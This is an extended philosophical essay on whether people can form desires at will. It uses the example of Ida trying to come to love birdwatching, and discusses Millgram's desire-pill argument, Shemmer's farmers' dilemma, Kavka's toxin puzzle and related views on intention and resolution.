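Hieronymi's argument is about belief and intention, and it is harder to apply to desire because it isn't clear what question someone answers by desiring something. One candidate is whether the object is worth having or doing for its own sake. If that is the question, Ida might come to want to watch birds by thinking about what there is to see at the marsh and concluding that it is worth seeing. But the change would then depend on value. She also couldn't make it for the reason she has, because her love for her father gives her a reason to have the desire but has no bearing on whether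 birds are worth watching for their own sake.

Answering this question also doesn't seem to guarantee having the desire. Hieronymi says that nothing can prevent people from believing what they conclude is true. But unless the simplest value theory is right, Ida can think well of birdwatching without wanting to do it, so people have less evaluative control over their desires than over their beliefs. Some desires, such as thirst, don't seem to involve answering any question.

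If Ida could form the desire to watch birds just by deciding to, Hieronymi's reasoning suggests that bringing herself to want this would be a basic action, but the wanting itself would not be something she did. Shemmer could accept this, because Ida would still have produced the desire intentionally and directly.

### Can reasoning give Ida a new desire?

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, defends the Humean view that reasoning can produce new desires only from existing ones. This would limit reasoning as a way to change one's desires, though it might seem more respectable than taking a pill. He presents this restriction as a truth about human psychology and thinks other possible agents might be different.

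Stephen Darwall offered an apparent counterexample. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware that people elsewhere are poor. At university she sees a film about textile workers who suffer from lung disease and low wages, and whose employers use violence to keep out unions. She is shocked and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that her vivid awareness of the workers' suffering moved her, and that she needed no earlier desire to relieve suffering. He asks why, if she had such a desire, she never looked into how she might act on it.

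Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock and dismay are evidence of an earlier desire that people not suffer. We usually feel displeasure when we learn that something we want is less likely than we thought, or when we see vivid images of something we are averse to. Her desire didn't show earlier because nothing in her town brought it to mind. Similarly, Sinhababu strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, but most days he doesn't think about it because he believes she is safe. The film's effect on people also seems to depend on what they already want. Sinhababu imagines a man called Pinkerton who sees the same film just as vividly, despises the workers, and looks for a job as one of the management's thugs.

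This reply is not conclusive. Darwall could say that Roberta was shocked because she saw that the workers were being wronged, and that seeing this both upset her and moved her to act. Sinhababu considers this kind of answer and argues that his own explanation is simpler. Everyone has to accept that desires move us when we are hungry or thirsty, and he explains Roberta's conduct without adding another source of motivation. So his argument works only if his simpler theory can explain every case.

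Suppose Ida likes solving puzzles. If she learns how hard it is to tell one warbler from another, she may reason her way to wanting to try it, but she would then want to watch warblers for the sake of the puzzle. Her wish to love birds doesn't help much either. Together with her belief about field guides, it gives her a reason to want a field guide, but that is an instrumental desire for something other than birds.

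Sinhababu's thesis limits only what reasoning can do, however, so it doesn't rule out desiring at will. It is compatible with pills, habits or head injuries changing a person's desires. It is also compatible with a person deciding to have a desire for the sake of something she already wants, as Ida would if she decided to love birds for her father's sake.

Sinhababu's account also bears on whether Ida could change her desire by shifting her attention. He holds, following Hume, that vivid images strengthen a desire a person already has. In Hume's example, Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the other Greeks' ships, and the Athenians heard only that it would be advantageous but unjust, so they voted unanimously against it. Hume suggested that they might have chosen differently if they could have pictured their navy ruling the sea, because "advantage" is too general an idea to excite anybody.

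Ida could similarly picture a kingfisher diving. If she already has a slight wish to see one, the image may make her more eager for a while. But if she has no such wish, and nothing else she wants is connected with kingfishers, then on Sinhababu's view the image has nothing to strengthen. This kind of attention seems better suited to strengthening an existing desire than to forming a new one, and the effect is temporary.

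### Deciding what one wants most

Derek Baker has argued that judging what one wants most can partly make it so. Imagine that Ida's neighbour Tom can't decide whether he would rather stay in the village or move closer to his grandchildren, and perhaps there is no fact yet about which he wants more. He concludes that he most wants to move. He then stops thinking about the garden he would have had, and he begins to mind each delay in selling the house. By the end of the month he does want to move more than he wants to stay, partly because he concluded that he did.

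Tom changed his desires by making a judgement, not by taking a pill or practising for months. Even so, the change was basic only if the judgement was itself part of wanting most to move. It is also hard to say whether the change was value-independent. Tom's conclusion was about his own mind, but people often find out what they want by thinking about what is good in each option. If he did this, his desires may have changed because of the merits of moving.

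Tom probably didn't change his desires intentionally either, since he was only trying to find out what they were. Suppose he had instead set out to judge that he most wanted to move, in order to make himself want it most. If his judgement were certain to make itself true, he could adopt it without disregarding the truth. Hieronymi allows that for a few unusual beliefs, the reasons that make them good to have also bear on whether they are true. But if a judgement only partly makes itself true, Tom needs some other ground for it, such as the pull he already feels towards his grandchildren. Ida has no such ground, so if she judged that she most wanted to watch birds, she would just be mistaken.

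### Where the dispute lies

The table sorts five things Ida might do, assuming that each succeeds and that the pill gives her the desire itself without first making birds more pleasant.

| What Ida does | Does she change her desire intentionally? | Is the change a basic action? | Is the change value-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiders whether birds are worth watching | Only if she does so in order to want to watch them | No | No |
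| Practises watching them | Yes | No | Usually not, but it may be if habit alone produces the desire |
| Shifts her attention to what is appealing about them | Yes, if that is her aim | No, although shifting her attention may be | Usually not |
| Takes a pill | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simply decides to want to watch them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on how Ida came to want to watch birds. After a winter of practice, she may have learned to see how finely a snipe is marked, and want to watch birds because of what she now sees in them. Or she may have become so used to going out on Saturdays that she misses the marsh when rain keeps her home, though birds look no better to her than they did in October. The change would be value-independent only in the second case.

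Few philosophers would deny that Ida could change her desire by reconsidering, practising or shifting her attention, though they disagree about how well these methods work. The dispute over desiring at will concerns the last row, where she changes her desire intentionally, as a basic action, and without any prior change in how good birdwatching seems to her. Smythe's claim that people lack basic control is only about this row. Millgram's argument is about any intentional, value-independent change, so it also covers the pill. Shemmer says the pill is meant to set aside the question of how the mechanism would work. If the pill could give Ida a genuine intrinsic desire, her inability to get one simply by deciding would look much more like her inability to blush at will.

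## Would something formed at will still be an intrinsic desire?

Suppose Ida takes the pill and wakes up keen to get to the marsh. There are two reasons to doubt that she now has an intrinsic desire to watch birds. First, she took the pill for her father's sake, so perhaps she only wants to please him. Second, she knows she could have had any desire she liked by taking a different pill, and perhaps nothing she could get so easily would count as a desire. Elijah Millgram turned the second doubt into an argument against instrumentalism, the view that practical reasons come from desires. Both doubts would also apply if she had formed the desire simply by deciding to.

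### Why Ida wanted the desire

*On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt 2009, first published in 1992) describes the familiar idea that a thing is useful because it leads to some desirable end outside itself. As the title suggests, it can also be useful to have final ends, which are things one pursues for their own sake. For example, a widower with nothing to get up for might be happier if he cared about growing roses. He would get this benefit only if he really cared about them. If he grew them merely to fill the time, he would probably be as bored as before. So the prospect of being happier gives him a reason to want to care about roses, but he would then care about the roses themselves.

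In *Choosing Ends* (2008, first published as an article in 1994), Schmidtz explains how a person can have a purpose in adopting a final end. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants to settle on a career but has no idea what she wants to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and pursues surgery as an end in itself. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a "maieutic" end, after the Socratic method of midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another goal. Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, but it doesn't follow that she pursues it for that reason.

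Someone might object that choosing a thing as a final end involves taking it to be good in itself, so a person's reason for choosing it must also be her reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz answers that whether people keep the same reasons is an empirical matter. He loves to write, and he may have encouraged this love in himself because he knew that good things happen to people who have it. His love of writing may even have got him his job. If his reason could never change, he would have no desire to write once he retired, which he finds implausible.

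Schmidtz also thinks that adopting an end often changes our attitude to it. A student who feels ambivalent about every subject may choose philosophy partly because she expects to come to see studying it as good in itself. Similarly, Ida could take the pill when she has no interest in birds, expecting that by morning she will want to watch them for their own sake.

This doesn't show that choosing an end can give someone a desire. Schmidtz defines ends as things people pursue, and a person can pursue something because she has decided to, without wanting it much. Kate might have got through her first year of medical school that way. But if Ida did acquire a desire by choosing to have it, her reason for choosing it would not have to be what she then wanted.

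### If her father loses interest

Suppose that a year later Ida's father gives up birdwatching because his eyesight is failing. If she wanted to watch birds only to share his mornings, she should stop wanting to once she realises she can no longer do so. Schmidtz makes the same point about Kate. If she became a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no grounds left for being a surgeon. But if Ida wants to watch birds for its own sake, her father's decision removes her reason for having acquired the desire without removing anything the desire depends on.

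Ida differs from Kate, though, in that she does not achieve her purpose just by coming to want to watch birds. Kate achieved her teenage goal by choosing surgery, so she no longer had to pursue it. Schmidtz compares this to owning a car, which he always values but has to go after only if the parking brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Ida still has to go to the marsh with her father, and she now goes both for his sake and for the birds. While she has the first motive, her getting up at five every Saturday is poor evidence that she has the second. She is more like Schmidtz as a writer, whose salary and love of writing both keep him at his desk until he retires.

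Ida's behaviour after her father stops is better evidence, but not conclusive. She might keep going because she has made friends at the marsh, in which case she could have a new instrumental desire. Or she might stay at home even though her desire was intrinsic, because the hide reminds her how well her father used to see. It would also help to know how she feels, for example whether she minds missing the spring migration when she has nobody to tell about it. If her desire was partly intrinsic and partly instrumental, we should expect it to weaken but not disappear.

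Suppose there were a second pill that removed the desire, and Ida would take it as soon as her father gave up birdwatching, to get her Saturdays back. This would show only that she wanted to have the desire for his sake, not that she never wanted to watch birds for its own sake. If she wanted to watch birds merely as a means to his company, she would not need a second pill, because the desire would go when she saw that birdwatching no longer served any purpose. If she has to take a pill to be rid of the desire, it was probably not just a desire for his company.

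### Desire and observation

Millgram (1993) begins his objection in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* by arguing that wanting something commits a person to its being desirable, much as believing something commits her to its being true. Ida might say that she wants to go to the marsh, but that going would do no one any good and she expects only to regret it. If she kept saying this, we would begin to doubt that she wanted to go.

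Millgram thinks people find out what is desirable partly through pleasure, which does for desire what observation does for belief. Someone who believes there is milk in the refrigerator can open the door and look. A woman called Michelle, who looks after office plants, tried to revive an almost leafless tree because replacing it would have been expensive. When the tree recovered she was thrilled, and she decided that her next job would involve caring for living things. On Millgram's view, she learned from her pleasure that reviving the tree was worth doing, and as a result she acquired a new end rather than just discovering a new way to get pleasure.

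If pleasure is a kind of evidence, it matters how we come by it. Millgram imagines someone who tries to acquire convictions by listening to well-groomed, sincere-sounding young men, without much caring whether what they say is true. Once he knows he is doing this, he will find it harder to be convinced. Similarly, Millgram thinks that if we know a pleasure doesn't depend on how desirable its object is, it comes to seem hollow and soon stops being a pleasure.

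In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argued that something similar goes wrong with a pill that produces desires. One can set out his argument in five steps:

1. A desire supports conclusions about what one has reason to do. If a person thinks it would be crazy to act on a state of mind, and so draws no such conclusions from it, that state is not a desire.
2. If a rational person knows that she could have had a state of mind just for the asking, whether or not its object was desirable, she will think it would be crazy to act on it.
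3. So the pill cannot give a desire to a rational person who knows what it does.
4. If instrumentalism were true, desires would give reasons without resting on anything further, and nothing in principle would stop a rational person from acquiring one in this way.
5. So instrumentalism is false.

The pill example leaves out the question of mechanism, so any remaining obstacle must be one of principle. Shemmer reads the argument as a reductio, in which Millgram supposes that instrumentalism is true and tries to derive something impossible from it.

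### Does it matter that Ida knows about the pill?

The second step is easiest to accept for belief. If Ida knew that she believed bitterns nest behind the pumping station only because a pill had made her believe it, she would be foolish to look for them there. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) raises a similar worry about intentions. If intending an end were enough to give someone a reason to take the means to it, she could create reasons at will, even for things she previously had no reason to do. The paper argues that this would conflict with how reasons guide deliberation and choice. Likewise, if Ida has no reason to watch birds on Tuesday, it may seem implausible that she could acquire one just by taking a pill at bedtime.

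But people often give themselves reasons. If Ida eats a bag of salted peanuts to make herself thirsty, she will soon have a reason to drink some water, and she shouldn't ignore her thirst just because she caused it. Millgram can explain this, since a glass of water does a thirsty person more good. So his objection must be to acquiring a desire regardless of how desirable its object is, or would be once one had the desire, and not to control as such. He could accept the pill that makes birdsong delightful, for example.

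Some ordinary desires also seem insensitive to the merits of their objects. A man may know that he supports his football team only because he grew up on one side of a river, and that the team on the other side is just as good. He still treats his wanting the team to win as a reason to stand in the rain and cheer. Millgram could reply that thirty years of following the team have made its matches worth more to him than others. This may be true, but it seems odd to say that the man had no desire when he was six and had followed the team for an hour.

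The first step has problems too. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may think it would be crazy to act on his craving, yet he seems to want the drug. Millgram might reply that the addict has some reason to take it, because it would bring relief, or that the craving is not a desire in Millgram's sense. Neither reply fits cases in which someone is drawn to a thing because it is bad. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, points out that perverse people can be moved by considerations that they know count against what they are doing. If people can be moved in this way, then Ida could think it silly to act on what the pill gave her and still want to watch birds.

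### Shoemaker's broccoli

Sydney Shoemaker replied to Millgram in 1997 with an example about broccoli. He argued that if we could change our taste for broccoli at will, there would be no reason we couldn't also change our desire to eat it at will. We can't change our tastes at will, but this is an empirical fact about us. Shoemaker concluded that our inability to desire at will is also empirical and not a matter of principle.

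Shemmer thinks this reply concedes too much. Shoemaker seems to assume that acquiring a desire for broccoli would be rational only if one first came to like the taste. In that case, the taste, rather than the desire, provides the reason for eating it, which is what Millgram believes and instrumentalists deny. The desire is also partly instrumental. To defend their view, instrumentalists would have to show that a rational person could change a desire at will even when it doesn't depend on a further end, such as a pleasant taste.

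Whether Shoemaker's reply succeeds depends on what he needed to prove. If the question is only whether people could ever control their desires, control over their tastes may be enough. It is not enough to show that a desire can change without any change in how good its object is or seems, because the broccoli eater changes what she wants by changing what she enjoys.

### What does the pill produce?

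Shemmer replies that we can't tell whether it would be crazy to act on what the pill produces until we know what that is. If it is a real desire, instrumentalists will say that it gives Ida a reason to watch birds. If it isn't, she may have no such reason, but then the pill did not do what its maker promised. Insisting from the start that acting on it would be crazy begs the question against instrumentalists, because it assumes that wanting something is not enough to give a person a reason. Shemmer adds that even if no pill could produce a real desire, people might still have some mechanism of their own for forming desires.

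He also appeals to how people treat ordinary desires. Many people think it is rational to buy an expensive gadget because they want it, as long as they can afford it and don't think that buying it does harm. They may think so even if, without that desire, they would consider the gadget unworthy of wanting. If they are right, a desire can give someone a reason without reflecting any prior merit in its object. Millgram would presumably say that they expect to enjoy the gadget, and that their purchase would be hard to understand if they didn't.

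Some desires would seem crazy to act on, however a person acquired them. If a pill made Ida want to touch every lamp post on the way to the station, most people would say that she had no reason to touch them, except perhaps to stop the urge from bothering her. They would say the same if she had had the desire since childhood. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that every desire gives a reason, but the pill doesn't cause it. If the pill instead made her want to watch birds, it wouldn't seem crazy for her to go and watch them, perhaps because we assume she would enjoy it. To rule that out, we would have to imagine that she wants to go although birds still bore her and she sees no point in it, and then people's verdicts would probably depend on whether they were already instrumentalists.

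Some instrumentalists think that only certain desires give reasons. Richard Brandt held that a desire gives a reason only if the person would keep it after learning all the facts. Others count only desires that are really the person's own, or that fit her plans. Shemmer argues that these conditions would not exclude all desires acquired at will, because people are not especially likely to disown a desire they have rationally chosen to have. Ida's desire would probably meet these conditions better than most, since she welcomes it and has kept her Saturdays free. If it failed one of them, she should not treat it as a reason, but that would not mean she couldn't have it.

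Shemmer denies that these conditions amount to admitting that desires need some independent ground. Suppose a man wants to go to the beach without knowing the weather, and would still want to go if he knew it was fine. On Brandt's view, his desire gives him a reason to go. The fine weather alone would not, because he might know about it and prefer to stay at home. His desire therefore helps to give him the reason, whereas on Millgram's view it would only point to a reason that already existed.

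Shemmer accepts Millgram's link between instrumentalism and desiring at will. He defends instrumentalism by claiming that people can desire at will, which he argues for separately. An instrumentalist who doubts this could instead say that desiring at will is possible in principle but that people happen to be unable to do it. This would answer Millgram, who argues that it is impossible in principle.

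### Is wanting like believing?

Many philosophers think it is impossible in principle to believe at will, and their arguments might also apply to desire. Williams held that nobody could knowingly adopt a belief regardless of its truth, and concluded that anyone who believed something at will would have to forget how she came to believe it. If she forgot every time, she would never know she had this ability, and Williams thought she would need to know this to have it.

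Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, thinks that Bennett's Credamites, who forget each time they will themselves to believe something, refute this argument. A Credamite can will himself to believe something only if he already thinks there is some evidence for it. If someone tells him that he willed a belief, he either rejects what he hears or loses the belief. But he knows that he and his neighbours will themselves to believe things from time to time, so he can know that he has the ability even though he can never identify one of his present beliefs as an example.

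To adapt Williams's argument to desire, we would have to find something that desires aim at, as beliefs aim at truth. If a desire is a disposition to act, there is no obvious candidate. Suppose a pill disposes Ida to do whatever she thinks will let her watch birds. She can keep that disposition without forgetting that the pill caused it. The same is true if her desire is a disposition to enjoy watching them, or if it consists in her brain's reward system treating watching them as a reward.

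The argument carries over most easily if desires are beliefs. Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, defends the view that wanting to do something is just believing that one has a reason to do it. He points out that we can change what people want by giving them evidence about reasons. Someone who wants to vote Conservative might stop wanting to if you persuaded him that he had no good reason to. If you offer a friend a spare ticket to China and ask whether she wants it, she will think about the food, the sights and the weather. If Gregory is right, Ida could desire at will to watch birds only if she could believe at will that she has a reason to watch them.

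Gregory has to explain why people often seem not to want what they believe they have reason to do. His example is Sally, who knows she has very good reasons to stop smoking but carries on. He thinks that Sally does want to stop but isn't motivated enough. He says that desire has the power to motivate people just as beer has the power to make them drunk, but neither always does so. He also considers hunger, which doesn't seem to be a belief about anything. He separates the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat, since a person on a religious fast may have the feeling without the desire.

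These replies make the theory more defensible, but they have an awkward result for Ida. Suppose she finds birds dull but already believes that their beauty is a reason to watch them. According to Gregory, she already wants to watch them and lacks only the motivation. Her wish to want to watch birds would then be a wish to be motivated by a desire she already has. This seems a strange description of her, though perhaps no stranger than saying that Sally wants to stop smoking even as she lights another cigarette.

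On Stampe and Oddie's view, to want something is for it to appear good to you, and something can keep appearing a certain way even when you know the appearance is unreliable. Two lines in a drawing may look unequal to someone who has just measured them and found them the same length. Similarly, birdwatching might still appear good to Ida even if she knew that it did so only because of a pill. On this view she would then still have the desire, so Millgram's first step would be false. Perhaps she should still give the appearance no weight in deciding what to do, as his second step implies.

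Hieronymi's own argument, that bringing oneself to believe something is different from believing it, doesn't depend on forgetting. But even if it applies to desire, it doesn't prove what Millgram needs, because it allows that a Credamite could bring himself to believe something as a basic action. So if desires are beliefs about reasons, a person with a Credamite's abilities could give herself a desire just by deciding to, provided she saw something in favour of the thing beforehand and forgot her decision afterwards. These conditions mean that she couldn't want just anything at any time, but they don't make it impossible in principle to form a desire at will.

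### Reasons to have a desire and reasons for wanting

Ida's love for her father gives her a reason to make herself want to watch birds. Smith takes up a suggestion by Judith Jarvis Thomson that would explain why it doesn't also give her a reason for wanting to watch them. Some states of mind have correctness conditions. A belief is correct if it is true, and Smith thinks that an intrinsic desire is correct if its object is intrinsically desirable. Thomson proposed that a reason for being in such a state is something that supports the claim that its correctness condition holds. If so, a reason for wanting to watch birds for its own sake would have to support the claim that watching them is desirable in itself, and her father's pleasure in her company doesn't support that claim.

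If Smith and Thomson are right, Ida would have a good reason to take the pill but might have no reason of this kind for the desire it gave her. Her desire would then be unsupported, but it would still be a desire, just as the many beliefs people hold without evidence are still beliefs. Ida also would not have to see the desire as a mistake. She may come to think that birds are worth watching, and then she will have a reason for wanting to watch them that she lacked when she took the pill.

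Smith has changed his mind about when an intrinsic desire is open to criticism. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that a person's intrinsic desires should be suitably general and should form a coherent and unified set. This leaves room for people to want very different things, so he added that everyone whose desires were beyond criticism would want the same things. He now thinks his argument for this addition fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, one a utilitarian and the other not, who each consider the other's premises carefully and reject them. We can't say whose premises are better without assuming what is desirable, which is what their agreement was supposed to establish.

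In his revised view, Smith starts by defining an agent as something that forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, whatever their circumstances. Someone might fail to do this because he interferes with his own later plans or because other people interfere with him. Smith concludes that ideal agents must have two intrinsic desires. They want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and they want not to interfere with anyone doing so, unless what that person wants would require interfering with others. An agent who lacks these desires is open to criticism, whatever else he wants.

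A love of birds is not on this list, so Ida is not at fault for lacking one. Nor does she seem to be at fault if she acquires one from a pill, provided that it fits with her other desires and doesn't lead her to interfere with anyone. Smith makes non-moral reasons depend on what a person happens to want, but not on how she came to want it. His revised view is therefore more compatible with desiring at will than Thomson's suggestion might lead one to expect. But his argument relies on the claim that the best agents are those who most reliably do what they have reason to do, and a follower of Hume might not see why falling short of this ideal makes anyone's desires open to criticism.

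Smith also thinks that an intrinsic desire involves both feeling and motivation, and that the two should go together. If Ida is pleased when she imagines watching birds because of what watching them is like, she should be disposed to go and watch them. He states this requirement only for people who have the feeling but lack the motivation. A pill might instead give Ida the motivation without the feeling, so that she went to watch birds every Saturday but felt nothing at the thought of it. On Smith's account, she would have only part of an intrinsic desire unless the pill also made her pleased at the thought.

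## Do problems of commitment show that people can desire at will?

Shemmer's separate argument that people can desire at will starts from a problem about two farmers, which goes back to David Hume. Joe's corn is ripe this week, and Martha's will be ripe next week. Each would lose part of the harvest by working alone. The effort of helping is a loss of 1 unit to the helper, and the help is a gain of 3 units to the person helped. Suppose that Joe and Martha care only about their own corn and about sparing themselves work, and that they will never deal with each other again.

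### The farmers' dilemma

Martha has to decide first. If she helps Joe this week, he will have 3. Next week he can stay at home and keep all 3, or help her and end up with 2, so he will stay at home. Martha can foresee this, so she doesn't help him. Both get 0, although both would have had 2 if they had helped each other. Joe can't solve the problem by telling her he will return the help, because she knows he would say so anyway.

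Philosophers usually take this to count against instrumentalism. Joe would do better if he were going to return the help, but instrumentalism seems to imply that next week he will have no reason to return it. Shemmer's *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason* mentions two views that the dilemma is supposed to favour. One is externalism, on which a person can have reasons that don't depend on what he wants. The other is the theory of resolute choice, on which it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was a good plan to adopt, even if dropping it would now serve one's desires better.

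Shemmer replies that the farmers are stuck only if Joe has no direct and intentional control over his desires. Most philosophers assume that people lack this control, but Shemmer thinks they have little to support that assumption. If Joe can desire at will, he can give himself an intrinsic desire to return Martha's help.

We can measure the strength of this desire by how much Joe would give up to satisfy it. Once Martha has helped him, staying at home is worth 3 to him, and helping her is worth 2 plus the strength of the desire, so he will help her if that strength is above 1. The table shows what each outcome is worth if the desire's strength is 1.5.

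| Outcome | Martha | Joe without the desire | Joe with the desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Martha helps | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both help | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

Before he has the desire, Joe also has a reason to acquire it. At that point he cares only about corn and effort, and by that measure the desire would take him from 0 to 2. Next week he will help Martha because that is what he most wants to do, so instrumentalists can say he is rational both when he acquires the desire and when he acts on it.

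A desire with a strength barely above 1 would leave Joe unreliable. If rain made the work twice as hard, helping would be worth only 2.5 to him even with a desire of strength 1.5, and he would stay at home. So he has some reason to make the desire stronger than it needs to be, though if he made it too strong, he might ruin his health to save a few of Martha's sheaves.

### What Martha has to know

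Joe's new desire gets him nothing unless Martha knows about it. She doesn't need to be certain, because she gains on average by helping him if she thinks the chance that he will help her is greater than one in three. But if she can't tell whether he has the desire, she will reason as she did before.

This is a serious difficulty, because if Joe changed his desire just by deciding to, Martha would have no outward steps to observe. She might try to infer the change from knowing that he is rational, that he can desire at will, and that the desire would be worth 2 to him. However, if this reasoning were enough to make her help him, Joe would get her help whether or not he formed the desire, and he would do better not to form it. Martha can work this out too, so she needs evidence of the desire itself, such as a change in how he talks about her field, and it must be hard for him to fake.

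### What if Joe drops the desire?

Suppose Martha can see on Monday that Joe really wants to return her help. She may still worry about Saturday, when his corn will be in the barn. If he can form a desire just by deciding to, he can presumably drop one in the same way. He would then stay at home and get 3. If Martha expects him to do this, she won't help him, and his new desire won't have solved the problem.

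But on Saturday Joe still has the desire, and he has to decide whether to drop it based on what he wants then. He wants to return Martha's help, and he can see that he won't if he stops wanting to. For Joe, keeping the desire and helping her is worth 3.5, while dropping it and staying at home is worth 3, so he has more reason to keep it. This is true whenever the desire's strength is above 1, which is also how strong it must be for him to help her. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, makes a more general claim about desires giving reasons for their own retention, but the argument here relies only on the fact that dropping this desire would stop Joe from doing something he wants to do.

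The desire gives Joe a reason to keep it only while he has it, so if a knock on the head removed it on Saturday, he would have no reason to get it back. Joe might also drop it irrationally. Shemmer (2005) thinks our rational capacities limit how far we use our ability to change our desires, just as they limit which desires we act on, although people sometimes behave irrationally in both cases. Martha would run a similar risk with anyone who had good reason to help her.

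Joe must also want to return the help whether or not he goes on wanting to. A man who orders pudding in advance usually wants to eat it only if he still feels like it when it comes. If he loses his appetite, he doesn't think he has missed anything. If Joe's desire to return the help were conditional in the same way, he could drop it without frustrating it, and save himself the effort.

The argument also works only if Joe wants to return the help, not if he wants to have satisfied desires, so the 3.5 isn't an amount of satisfaction he is trying to get. If he cared about satisfying his desires as such, he could replace his desire to help Martha with an equally strong desire to stay at home, which would bring him to 4.5. He could then keep adding desires for whatever was going to happen anyway.

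Martha still has to worry about what Joe may have done before he formed the desire to return her help. At that time, the best plan by his own standards was to acquire the desire, get her help, then lose the desire on Saturday and stay at home. Once he has the desire he will reject this plan, but he might already have paid someone to slip a desire-removing pill into his tea on Friday night. He would then spend the week sincerely wanting to return her help, but never return it. So Martha needs to know what Joe wants and also that he has not arranged to stop wanting it.

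### A million dollars for an intention

A person can want something while planning to stop wanting it, but it seems impossible to intend something while planning to abandon the intention. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) builds a puzzle on this apparent difference. Suppose a billionaire shows Ida a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she does. If so, she will have the money tomorrow morning and will be free to change her mind.

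Ida will find this intention hard to form because by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make her ill. If she plans to form the intention and then change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink it. Kavka says that at most she intends to intend. Hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink it would give her an excellent reason to drink it, but the contract rules out external incentives, as well as hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she may be left gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink it.

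Kavka concluded that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, rather than commands that we can give ourselves whenever we like. Those reasons constrain our intentions much as evidence constrains our beliefs. Ida has a very good reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it.

People do sometimes form intentions because of the benefits of having them. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) mentions someone who settles a question now to put it out of her mind and get on with an important task. If Ida couldn't concentrate because she was choosing between two trains, she might pick one for this reason. But she would have a reason to take either train, and she has none to drink the toxin.

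Harman (1998), in another piece called *The Toxin Puzzle*, asks whether someone in Ida's position would really have no reason to drink. He accepts that if she can see that she will have no reason to drink, she will find it hard to intend to. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, lists Harman among the philosophers who think drinking would be rational. Shemmer cites Harman's piece as a notable exception to the usual assumption that people cannot control their intrinsic desires intentionally and directly.

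These two positions fit together if a new intrinsic desire supplies the missing reason. Suppose Ida would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of illness. If she could make herself want to drink the toxin for its own sake, slightly more than she wants to avoid the illness, she would have sufficient reason to drink it tomorrow. Knowing this, she could intend to drink it in the ordinary way. She would drink it and be ill, but by her present standards she would still be about $990,000 better off. In the morning she would have no more reason to drop the desire than Joe has on Saturday.

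Kavka grants that promising oneself to drink the toxin could help a person who took pride in never breaking such promises. Rudy-Hiller similarly sets aside masochists, since the prospect of suffering would give them a reason to drink. So someone who already had a suitable intrinsic desire could earn the money. The dispute is over whether Ida, who has no such desire, could acquire one by midnight.

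Ida might also have trouble with the contract, because the billionaire might call the desire a gimmick even though it would not be an external incentive. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, discusses a stricter version of the offer, in which Ida must be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink. If desires give reasons, she could not meet this condition by giving herself a desire to drink, because she would then expect to have a reason.

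If Ida managed to want to drink the toxin, this would be a clearer case of desiring at will than Joe's. Joe can think about how hard Martha worked in his field and what her harvest means to her. If he comes to want to help her as a result, the change depends on value. There is nothing good about drinking the toxin, so Ida would have to come to want it without first seeing anything good in it. Millgram thinks this kind of change could not produce a real desire.

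### Sticking to the best plan

David Gauthier thinks that Ida can win the money without changing what she wants. As Levy explains, he asks her to compare whole courses of action. She can intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, or do neither, and the first would leave her much richer. She would do better still by forming the intention and then changing her mind, but Gauthier says that she cannot adopt this course because nobody can coherently plan to go back on her own intention. Drinking is rational because it is part of the best course open to her. She should reconsider only if carrying out her plan would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it.

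By Gauthier's test, Joe should also help Martha. He gets 2 if he returns her help, whereas he would have 0 if he had never planned to return it, because she would not have helped him. It doesn't matter that he could now get 3 by staying at home. If this is right, the farmers can cooperate without any new desires, provided that Martha knows Joe reasons this way.

Levy objects that the best available course of action can include an irrational part. Gauthier judges courses of action by comparing their outcomes. If that is the right test, it seems arbitrary not to apply it to single actions too, and drinking the toxin has a worse outcome than not drinking it. Gauthier also argues that people who stick to good plans do better in the long run than people who decide afresh each time. Levy answers that this could be true even if some of those plans required irrational actions. Ida also cannot settle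 the matter by noticing how profitable it would be to believe that drinking is rational, since Gauthier himself accepts that a belief's benefits have no bearing on its truth.

Levy's objection doesn't affect the proposal that Joe form a new desire. If his desire to return Martha's help has a strength of 1.5, helping her is better for him than staying at home, even when he considers the act of helping by itself. This gives Shemmer's solution an advantage over Gauthier's, but only if Joe can form the desire.

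### Resolving to do it

Joe might instead make a resolution. Richard Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* describes a resolution as an intention whose function is partly to withstand contrary desires one expects to have. For example, someone who judges in the morning that she ought to work that evening, but knows she will be tempted to do something else, can resolve to work. If she then unreasonably gives in, she is weak-willed. Similarly, Joe could resolve on Monday to help Martha next week, and do it even though by then he would much rather stay at home.

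An instrumentalist could reply that if Joe sticks to his resolution, he must have a strong desire to be resolute. Holton considers and rejects this explanation, mainly because it doesn't match the experience of sticking to a resolution, which usually takes effort and doesn't feel like one desire simply proving stronger than another. He adds that people who regulate their emotions, attention or thoughts against their inclinations show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. He attributes their success to willpower, which he regards as a separate faculty. He admits that choosing from an attractive menu can also involve a struggle, but thinks it feels different. The physical signs show that these people are making an effort, but not that a faculty distinct from desire produces it.

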